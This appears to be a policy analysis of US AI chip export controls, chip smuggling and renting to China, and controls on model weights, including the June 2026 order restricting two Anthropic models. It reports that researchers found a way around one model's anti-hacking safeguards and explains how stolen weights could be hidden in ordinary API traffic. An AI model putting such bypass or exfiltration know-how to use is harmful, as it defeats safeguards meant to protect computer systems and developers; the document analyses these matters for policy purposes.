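| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Model built on press reports |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) | CNAS's model, extended |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Alleged cases, and a market model based on CNAS's |
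| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or about 1.1 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents | SemiAnalysis's own data |

The first three rows agree fairly well, but partly because the later estimates draw on CNAS's. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three would be off in the same direction. SemiAnalysis's figure covers almost a year more of smuggling than Epoch AI's, so the two could be consistent.

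Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That could be true globally, since the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. But their share of China's AI compute is the relevant measure for judging the control.

### What is established about Megaspeed

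In November 2026 the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) took the unusual step of publishing a joint statement about an open investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 for possible export violations. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That same month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

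Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own inquiry into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025. No American charges were public by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

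The evidence that chips reached China comes from journalists. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 could be in China, but could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled. In late November, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that a Chinese data centre linked to Huang contained Blackwell equipment, including one of Nvidia's most powerful racks. That makes it more likely that someone smuggled chips. Serial numbers would show whether the equipment had belonged to Megaspeed.

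*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report about enforcement. Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the investigators in August 2025, and Commerce later paused its investigation. Unnamed sources also said the Justice Department had asked for the pause, which is common when prosecutors take over a case. The order of events doesn't show that Nvidia influenced the decision. The press has also reported espionage allegations against Huang, but these are unproven and, even if true, would not show how many chips reached China.

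### Renting chips abroad

Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies (Grunewald, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026). That was generally legal. BIS had concluded in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley’s *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS issued both opinions before anyone trained large AI models in rented data centres.

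From November 2023, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia needed a licence to buy advanced chips, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without that licence and rent them to the subsidiary.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total available compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of it comes from domestic chipmakers and renting. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Half of 2.8 million is 1.4 million, and subtracting Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips leaves about 700,000 rented ones. This figure is very rough because it combines three uncertain estimates made for different dates, and it could easily be off by half a million.

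A rival gains less from renting chips than from owning them. The provider can cut off a customer, keep records of its use and hand them to investigators, and in a war the chips would be outside China. In an article published by CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argue for such reasons that America should rent chips to China rather than sell them.

The argument that American officials can cut off rented chips works better for running models than for training them. A tenant that trains a model abroad can download the weights and keep them after the lease ends or an official cuts off the chips. The cutoff would only prevent the tenant from training its next model on those chips.

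### Uneven rules among partners

Both smuggling and renting are easier because the main restriction is American law. Singapore charged three people with fraud in a case involving $390 million of servers that press reports linked to Nvidia chips. Fraud requires someone to have lied to a supplier. If a buyer told the truth and still sent the chips to China, Singapore might have no offence to prosecute, although the United States would. Selling the chips within China is not illegal, according to Epoch AI.

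Enforcement depends on cooperation between the United States and other governments, which has been patchy on both sides. Singapore asked Washington for help with its Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. In the 1990s, Germany and Britain did not enforce American limits on reselling computers.

Differences between allies' export rules matter less for AI chips than they did for many Cold War goods, because no ally makes a full substitute for Nvidia's best products. The United States can therefore restrict the first sale without its allies' help. It has much less control over what happens to a chip after delivery, and a crackdown in one country can send smugglers to another.

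### The rule of 19 November 2026

The chip provisions of Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deal with both renting and diversion. The rule has three main parts:

- **Rented computing.** Exporters need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case.
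- **Five more countries.** Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, if the exporter reports the shipments.
- **Chip factories.** Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule leaves designers in restricted locations fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes it harder to order AI chips from a foreign factory under a false description.

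The rule also formally ended the earlier control on model weights.

A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work as a unit. A data centre that takes on Chinese tenants after receiving its chips also needs a licence. A data centre that already served Chinese tenants above the limit has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.

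| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips at the 12 million limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | About 330 |
| Nvidia B300, as used in GB300 racks | 60,000 | 200 |

A GB300 rack holds 72 chips, so three racks would exceed the limit.

At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 760 H100s do about 2.6 × 10^22 operations a day. On Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, they would need about five months to train DeepSeek's R1 and seven years to train GPT-5. The limit still allows a Chinese company to rent enough compute to train a model like R1, but not a leading one. If training methods keep improving threefold a year, 760 H100s will be able to train much better models in a few years. Officials would then have a security reason to lower the limit, while businesses would probably ask for a higher one because ordinary data centres would exceed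 it with a handful of chips.

The limit is easier to avoid when running models than when training them. If each copy of a model occupies eight H100s, one data centre can run 95 copies for Chinese companies without a licence. A company that rents from 20 data centres with no links between them could run 1,900 copies. The rule therefore restricts training more than it restricts running many copies, although the security case for limiting compute is strongest where many copies are needed.

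The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what people see in online shops and on social media, on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat. That is plausible, but chips used to recommend videos can be switched to training a model. The exemption is safe only if data centres monitor what their tenants run.

BIS's stated reasons are specific and include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and coordinated cyber-espionage. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, described a broader aim in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying the rule would also help protect America's lead in AI.

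### The exclusion for American companies

Suppose an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each want 10,000 B200s for data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor. The American company can order them at once, as long as its supplier reports the shipment. The Malaysian company needs a licence. If the licence takes four months and each chip would have earned $3 an hour, the delay costs the Malaysian company about $86 million in revenue. It may also lose its customers to the American company.

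There is a reasonable security argument for treating them differently. American prosecutors can demand an American company's records, seize its assets and charge its managers, whereas a front company in Singapore can close before investigators get there. The Supermicro case shows that people at American companies may also divert chips, but that prosecutors can reach them.

The exclusion applies to the licence for the five countries but not to the one for rented computing. An American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company. This suggests the measure was not meant only to help American cloud companies, because it restricts their business with Chinese customers.

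But the location of a company's headquarters is a crude guide to how well anyone can supervise it. A Japanese or British company in Singapore gets no exclusion, even if it accepts inspections and has never lost a chip. BIS inspected Megaspeed with Singapore's help, so supervising foreign companies is possible. A rule aimed only at preventing diversion could have excluded any company that passed regular audits. Officials may have chosen headquarters as the test because they are easy to check, but the choice also gives American companies an advantage that well-run foreign ones can't earn.

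Better evidence should become available as BIS applies the rule:

- **Licensing times.** If audited Malaysian companies get licences within a few weeks, the exclusion is mostly a convenience. Long waits for companies with good records would suggest protection.
- **Checks on American companies.** The supervision argument requires somebody to read the reports and count the chips. If BIS never inspects the excluded data centres, it isn't using the advantage that justifies excluding them.
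- **Past diversion.** BIS could publish how many missing chips passed through American-owned and locally owned data centres in the five countries. The same figures would show why Brazil is on the list, since the best-known cases involve South-East Asia.
- **Responses to comments.** The public can comment until 19 January 2027. Refusing to extend the exclusion to foreign companies with equal safeguards, without giving a security reason, would be fairly strong evidence of industrial policy.

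Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers*, 2026). Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. These threats may produce quick cooperation, but a government that sees its own cloud companies put at a disadvantage has less reason to volunteer information about smugglers.

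### Two bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. CNAS recommended a similar check using software. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it can sign. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China.

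Smugglers could disconnect a chip so that it never replied. Investigators would not know where the chip was, but they would know which buyer to visit, and much sooner than they learned about Megaspeed. The method would do nothing about renting, because a Chinese customer can use a chip that stays in Malaysia. According to Faisal, senators had agreed by 3 December 2026 to add a chip-tracking bill to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed it.

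The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to control foreign access to chips over a network. The November rule works indirectly, by requiring a licence to move chips to a data centre or change how it uses them. A data centre owner could argue that taking on a new customer transfers nothing, especially since BIS said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. The act would largely settle that argument. The House passed it in January 2026, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation.

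### Telling erosion from failure

A control that leaks may still delay China. This example assumes that China would have 6 million H100-equivalents without any controls. ChinaTalk estimates that it has 2.8 million, and it would have about 1.4 million without the smuggled and rented ones. Using the earlier formula, with methods improving threefold and compute doubling each year, a control without leaks would delay China by almost ten months. The leaking control delays it by about five months, so the leaks remove about half the delay.

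The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 6 million. If China would have had only 3 million without controls, the leaking control would delay it by two weeks and could fairly be called a failure. People who call the controls a failure because smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips leave out the chips that China wanted but never got.

Prices give some evidence about those missing chips. One smuggler handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 each. Another case in Epoch AI's data implies an ordinary price of about $25,000. A buyer who pays double gets half as many chips for the same money, so the control constrains even buyers who evade it. But CNAS also cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage. Subsidies or badly used data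 centres might explain the lower rental prices.

Whether to tighten a leaking control depends on how many more chips that would block and how much more it would cost, not on the totals. CNAS supported a White House request to raise BIS's budget by $122 million, from $191 million to $313 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents. If the extra money stopped half of that, it would cost about $500 per chip and add 18 days to the delay. If it stopped only 5,000 chips, it would cost about $24,000 per chip and add about nine hours. The Commerce and Justice Departments report that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, but the number of defendants doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

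The count should also subtract any chips that buyers replace by other means. If a crackdown on smuggling leads Chinese companies to rent 100,000 chips abroad instead of using 100,000 smuggled ones, it has not reduced the number of chips they can use, although the chips may now be where their owner can switch them off. An assessment should weigh the net figure against the budget, delays for honest buyers and lost goodwill in partner countries.

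Relaxing a control can also weaken it more than smuggling does. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that with no American AI chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026. If the United States allowed sales of the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, IFP estimated that the advantage would fall to less than 4 times. The figure of 31 is too high because some smuggling does occur, but even smuggling that doubled China's new supply would still leave the advantage at about 15 times.

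The clearest sign that a control had failed would be smuggled chips selling in China for about the same price as legal chips elsewhere, and Chinese developers having as many as they could use. The control would then add almost nothing to what those buyers paid, while exporters and honest customers still bore its costs.

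## Judging controls on model weights

Someone smuggling 100,000 chips into China has to move each one physically, but model weights are a file that can be copied. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in eight bits, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable disk and crosses a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there.

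People abroad can benefit from a model by stealing its weights, downloading them if the developer has published them, or using the model online. The US government tried to control transfers of weights in January 2025 and the use of two models in June 2026, but it did not try to control the publication of weights.

### Protecting a file

Leaks weaken a chip control gradually. If smugglers get 5 per cent of the chips China wants past the control, China gets only that 5 per cent. But a single theft of weights gives the thief the whole model. Suppose each data centre that stores a copy has a 5 per cent chance per year of losing it to a thief, independently of the others. The weights then have a 95 per cent chance of staying safe for the year if one data centre stores them, and about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) if ten do.

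Chip controls also limit the damage from stolen weights, because the thief needs chips to run the model. At eight bits per weight, one copy of a trillion-weight model needs about eight H200s. The damage also shrinks over time, because a stolen copy stays at the level it had when it was taken, and weights go out of date faster than chips.

Remote use is the easiest to stop, because the developer can switch it off within hours. But the developer often doesn't know who is sending the requests, and a foreign intelligence agency can open an account through an American front company.

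The weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps them secret) are fairly controllable by the 1995 Stanford study's criteria for computers, because there are few copies and few companies hold them. If the weights leak, they become much less controllable than any computer was.

### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States had already tried to control encryption software, which people could copy for free. Until 1996 the State Department licensed most of it as a munition. The specific security claim was that strong encryption would stop American intelligence agencies from reading foreign communications. The FBI had a similar worry about criminals.

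The control relied on the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, such keys, and a machine that tries a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. A 56-bit key would take the same machine up to 2.3 years, and a 128-bit key far longer than the age of the universe. American customers could get Netscape's web browser with 128-bit keys, while most foreign customers got 40-bit keys.

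Unlike the chip rules, this control had hardly any American beneficiaries. Software companies had to either make two versions of a product or sell everyone the less secure one, and foreign competitors could advertise stronger security. So the industrial effects give little reason to doubt that officials wanted to protect intelligence gathering.

In 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department. His order said that these exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about foreign availability were too sensitive to publish or for a court to review. Foreign availability was the strongest objection to the control, and officials therefore did not have to answer it. The order outlasted the policy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) cites it among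 its legal authorities.

In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University and the software company Network Associates identified 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong methods that the American rules restricted. Network Associates sold encryption and wanted looser rules, but anyone could check the list.

Still, the number of products is weak evidence of how many people used them. Most people abroad kept whatever encryption came with their American browser or email program. The control therefore probably kept a lot of ordinary traffic readable for years, but it worked worst against the people officials feared most, since a foreign ministry or a careful terrorist could choose from 167 strong products.

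Published code caused a different problem. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a printed book of encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, later printed its source code as books, shipped them legally to Europe and scanned the pages back into computers. In May 1999 a federal appeals court panel held that requiring licenses to export encryption source code unlawfully restrained speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

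Under new rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to private customers after a one-time technical review, except in seven countries that the US government accused of supporting terrorism. Anyone could post published source code online if they told the government where it was. By then the software industry had lobbied for years, and more than half of the House had sponsored a bill to end most of the controls. The relaxation served commercial interests, but the security case had also weakened, since foreign products were multiplying and the courts might have struck down part of the control.

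### Where the comparison fails

Encryption methods are published in journals, and a good programmer can turn one into working software in weeks. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes a great deal of computing. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s need about a month to do 10^26 operations. That costs $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. Few organisations can do this, so a survey like the one in 1999 would find very few foreign equivalents of the best closed models.

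The quality of the substitute also matters more for models than for encryption. A Finnish encryption program with a 128-bit key was as hard to break as an American one, so one good foreign product could completely replace the restricted American product. An open model from six months ago is only a partial substitute for a new closed model, although it will be good enough for many tasks.

Encryption also ran on any personal computer, whereas each running copy of a large model needs expensive servers. These differences make closed weights easier to control than encryption was. That advantage disappears once a developer publishes weights of similar quality, because anyone with the servers can then use them, just as anyone could use PGP.

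### The January 2025 control

The Diffusion Rule introduced the first export control on weights, under the classification 4E091. It covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials would refuse licences by default. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, companies could still send weights to users in 18 friendly places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, without a licence.

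BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad. It extended the foreign direct product rule by treating a data centre full of American AI chips as a factory and the weights as its product. A company in the Gulf that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence to export its own weights.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists advanced military and intelligence uses, cyber attacks, mass surveillance, and non-experts building weapons of mass destruction as the threats it addresses. The rule fits military and intelligence uses and cyber attacks better than it fits non-experts building weapons. A foreign intelligence service might well steal a closed model to attack American networks. A non-expert who wants help with a chemical weapon is more likely to use a model that anyone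 can download, and the rule exempted such models. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences, but such specialised models have taken a small fraction of the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations to train.

American developers of closed models already had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights out of China, so the rule would have had more effect on how companies stored weights in other countries. American and allied companies could have kept them in most third countries only if the data centre met security standards, which included separate machines for the weights, checks on staff, guards or alarms with a 15-minute response time, and no windows in the server rooms.

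One of these requirements dealt with slow theft over the internet. BIS told operators to calculate how long extracting the weights through each connection would take, given how much data the connection normally sends. If it would take six months or less, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully checked interface. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires sending about 63 kilobytes a second, equivalent to roughly 10,000 English words. A popular model's servers may send more than that in ordinary answers, so a thief could hide the weights in that traffic unless the interface blocked everything except answers.

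A government that only wanted to help American companies would have no reason to impose these costs on them. But the condition on ownership also gave them a commercial advantage. An American cloud company could store the weights in India or Brazil, while an Indian or Brazilian company with equally good safeguards needed a licence. The November 2026 rule gives American companies the same kind of advantage in Johor.

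The rule didn't restrict the use of the models. BIS wrote that it was not prohibiting access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to a model. A foreign customer could therefore send questions to a model whose weights it could not have. This makes sense if the main worry is theft, because a provider can watch its users and cut them off.

### The compute threshold

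A limit on training compute is easy to apply because developers know how much they used, but training compute is a poor measure of danger. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, GPT-5 would have been below the limit, while Grok 3, an earlier and weaker model, would have been above it at about 3.5 × 10^26 operations.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that the control did not cover closed models less powerful than the best open model, even if they exceeded the limit. DeepSeek's open R1 outscored Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index, so if officials had judged power by such scores, the rule would have covered neither GPT-5 nor Grok 3.

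The limit would also have weakened quickly. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 took about 1.3 × 10^25 by November 2026. A developer could then have trained an equally capable model while staying well below the limit. BIS could have lowered the limit, but it would have had to do so repeatedly, bringing more companies under the rule each time.

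### What it could have protected

The exemption for models weaker than the best open one was sensible, because guarding a closed model achieves little when a better one is free to download. But it meant the control could protect only closed models' lead over open ones. Estimates of that lead in 2026 ranged from about four to eight months.

Suppose a closed model leads by eight months and a foreign government would otherwise have stolen it three months after its release. Preventing the theft delays that government's access to that level of capability by five months. If the lead is four months, the delay is one month.

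A lead of a few months can be useful. CAISI found a larger gap in hacking than in science questions, and defenders with a better model than attackers can repair many flaws in five months. The benefit is much smaller for weapons programmes that take years. So the security case for 4E091 was strongest for cyber attacks, and it depended on whether storage standards prevented theft.

The rule also gave companies that found the licence requirement too burdensome an incentive to avoid it by publishing the weights. Publication would spread the capability much further than a sale to one foreign customer.

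### Non-enforcement and repeal

Nobody can measure the control's effect, because it never operated. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. It also told GAO that it had acted to protect industry from the rule's harmful effects.

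These are industrial policy reasons. The department could have argued that storage standards would not stop thieves, or that open models had made the control pointless, but GAO's account mentions neither argument. The security threats BIS had described four months earlier had not obviously shrunk.

Repeal took another eighteen months. On 26 February 2026 BIS sent the White House a draft rule to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May GAO decided that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion.

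BIS finally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in the rule that restricted rented computing. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept some other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide reach of its authority over foreign-made chips. Officials had therefore reviewed the old rule part by part and chosen to drop the control on weights. They did not replace it, so the storage standards for weights ended too.

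### Extending the control to open weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration said that the rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights (White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). According to Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025), the exemption reflected the government's assessment of the risks and benefits at the time. A later government could therefore reach a different conclusion.

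Requiring a licence for open weights would amount to a ban on publishing them, since a developer can't apply for a licence for every person who might download a file. It would also revive the constitutional argument about encryption code. The government would have a somewhat stronger case this time, because programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody reads model weights that way. No court has settled the question.

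American developers that sell access to closed models are the most likely to gain from controls on model weights. Customers who now run a free American model would have to pay for access or look elsewhere. American companies that publish weights would lose, as would the universities and start-ups that build on those weights. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot could go on publishing, and would have fewer competitors for customers who want to run a model on their own machines.

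That market is already large. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open models grew from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, attracts people who like to compare prices and switch, and it misses customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The figure therefore greatly overstates the Chinese share of the whole market, but it is still good evidence that users who can choose freely don't need an American open model.

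A control on open weights would improve security only if the American model were better than every foreign open model at something dangerous. For example, if the best American open model were six months ahead of the Chinese ones at finding software flaws, publishing it would permanently give everyone that extra ability. Someone judging such a proposal should first ask how American and foreign open models compare at the dangerous task, and be wary if the proposal covers all open models above a certain size.

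### The order of 12 June 2026

The June 2026 order restricted use, which the Diffusion Rule had not restricted. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, with safeguards against using it for hacking. Mythos 5, which went to fewer customers, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

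On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever that person was. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick named a threat in his letter. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn, reports that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. One can reconstruct most of a testable security claim from this and what officials told the company. The harm was foreign attacks on American computer systems, the capability was finding flaws and writing programs to exploit them, and the input was a model whose safeguards someone could get around.

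The government has not published evidence that Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed could do more than its rivals, so it is unclear how much difference the order would make. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were already known and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. If so, a Russian agency lost almost nothing on 12 June. Anthropic had reason to play down the problem, because it had sales to protect and had confidentially filed to list its shares. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company, and they would have been among the first to suffer from a dangerous model.

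Accounts of the days before the order also differ. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that officials asked the company to pause the release and sent the letter when that request failed. It also reports that Anthropic said nobody had told it why. Both accounts could be true if officials learned of the bypass only after the tests.

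### The legal grounds

The letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses. The first lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

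Both powers apply to exports, and it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything, because the weights stayed on its servers and BIS had long said that remote access was not an export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the order stretches laws about technology transfers to cover mere use. The letter relied on a power that BIS would gain under the Remote Access Security Act, which is still before Congress.

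Mayer Brown thinks that what the public knows about the models' abilities gives a factual basis for the fear that foreign military intelligence could use them. But it finds no precedent for using that fear to require licences for every foreign person in every country. Such a requirement covers people who are not military intelligence users, such as a Canadian nurse, whereas the regulation that the letter cited names particular countries.

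Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside, partly on the ground that it exceeded the department's statutory powers. That is the only kind of claim about the statute that courts still hear after *Changji Esquel*. The order was withdrawn less than three weeks after it was issued, which probably left the court with little to decide, so the government's legal theory remains untested.

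### Another company's warning

Mayer Brown writes that the order followed a warning from another American company, which told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)).

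If the report is right, Amazon's interest is unclear. It develops its own models and rents computing to OpenAI, so it might gain from Anthropic's trouble. But it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells access to Anthropic's models, so it stood to lose money from the order. A warning from a company that stands to lose money by giving it is more credible than one from a pure competitor. Amazon also would not have controlled what the government did with the information, and it could have expected the government to quietly request a repair.

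The government's own procedure matters more. Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. He said that assessing models was the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department, but the department has not published an assessment of Fable 5 from before 12 June. If CAISI had tested the bypass and compared the results with those from other models, that would be strong evidence for a security purpose. If officials acted on the company's word alone, they might still have been sincere, but they would have had little idea whether the order would do more good than harm.

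### Exemptions and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic.

Releasing Mythos 5 first, although it had fewer safeguards, fits the stated concern. If someone can bypass the safeguards, safety depends on knowing who the users are, and officials had a list of Mythos 5's users. They could not have had one for Fable 5, which Anthropic offered to hundreds of millions of people. The inclusion of foreign employees shows that officials no longer treated nationality as the main risk, at least inside vetted organisations.

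On 30 June Lutnick withdrew both controls. He cited a new evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "now" implies that something had changed, and in a letter four days earlier he had credited Anthropic with "significant progress" on the risks. Neither side has publicly explained which safeguards improved or by how much.

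Anthropic had also committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Lutnick's 26 June letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This might be a sensible way to catch the next bypass early, but it might also be a concession that the government wanted anyway and could now demand.

### Weighing the motives

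Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already bad. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The outlet that published *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported in June that parts of the National Security Agency had lost access to Mythos 5 because of that dispute. This shows that some officials were willing to give up a useful security tool over the dispute, but it doesn't show that Lutnick was one of them.

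The table compares three possible purposes: stopping foreign spies from using the models, punishing Anthropic, and pushing all AI developers to clear new models with the government.

| Feature of the order | Stopping spies | Punishing Anthropic | Pushing developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named a capability and feared users | Expected | Possible as a pretext | Possible |
| Covered one company's models | Only if rivals' models lacked the problem | Expected | Possible, as an example to others |
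| Covered allied nationals and staff in the US | Too broad, except as a stopgap | Expected, since it forced a full shutdown | Possible |
| Published no reasons | Partly: details could help attackers | Expected | Unhelpful, since others need to know what to avoid |
| Readmitted vetted users first | Expected | Unlikely | Possible |
| Ended after 18 days of talks | Expected if safeguards improved | Unlikely without a large concession | Expected once the company agreed to cooperate |

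A desire to punish Anthropic explains why the government issued the order better than it explains how the order ended. An official with that motive could have kept Fable 5 unavailable for months, since courts can barely review such decisions, and the delay would have hurt Anthropic just as it was about to sell shares. Instead, technical staff from both sides met almost every day, and the government settled in under three weeks.

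The government's treatment of OpenAI also suggests that the order to Anthropic wasn't a punishment. On 26 June a rival developer, which Graylin and Rosenwasser identify as OpenAI, announced that it would release its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. So Anthropic was not the only company whose models worried officials. But OpenAI got a request before its release, while Anthropic got an order after its own, and the public record doesn't show whether this difference was due to the bypass, a refusal to pause, or the quarrel with the Department of War.

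There is better evidence that officials wanted to influence developers in general. Ten days before the order, the president had set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. In July, a congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, how the government could make the next company come forward, and he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Influencing other developers may not have been the purpose on 12 June, but his answer shows that he was using the episode that way a month later.

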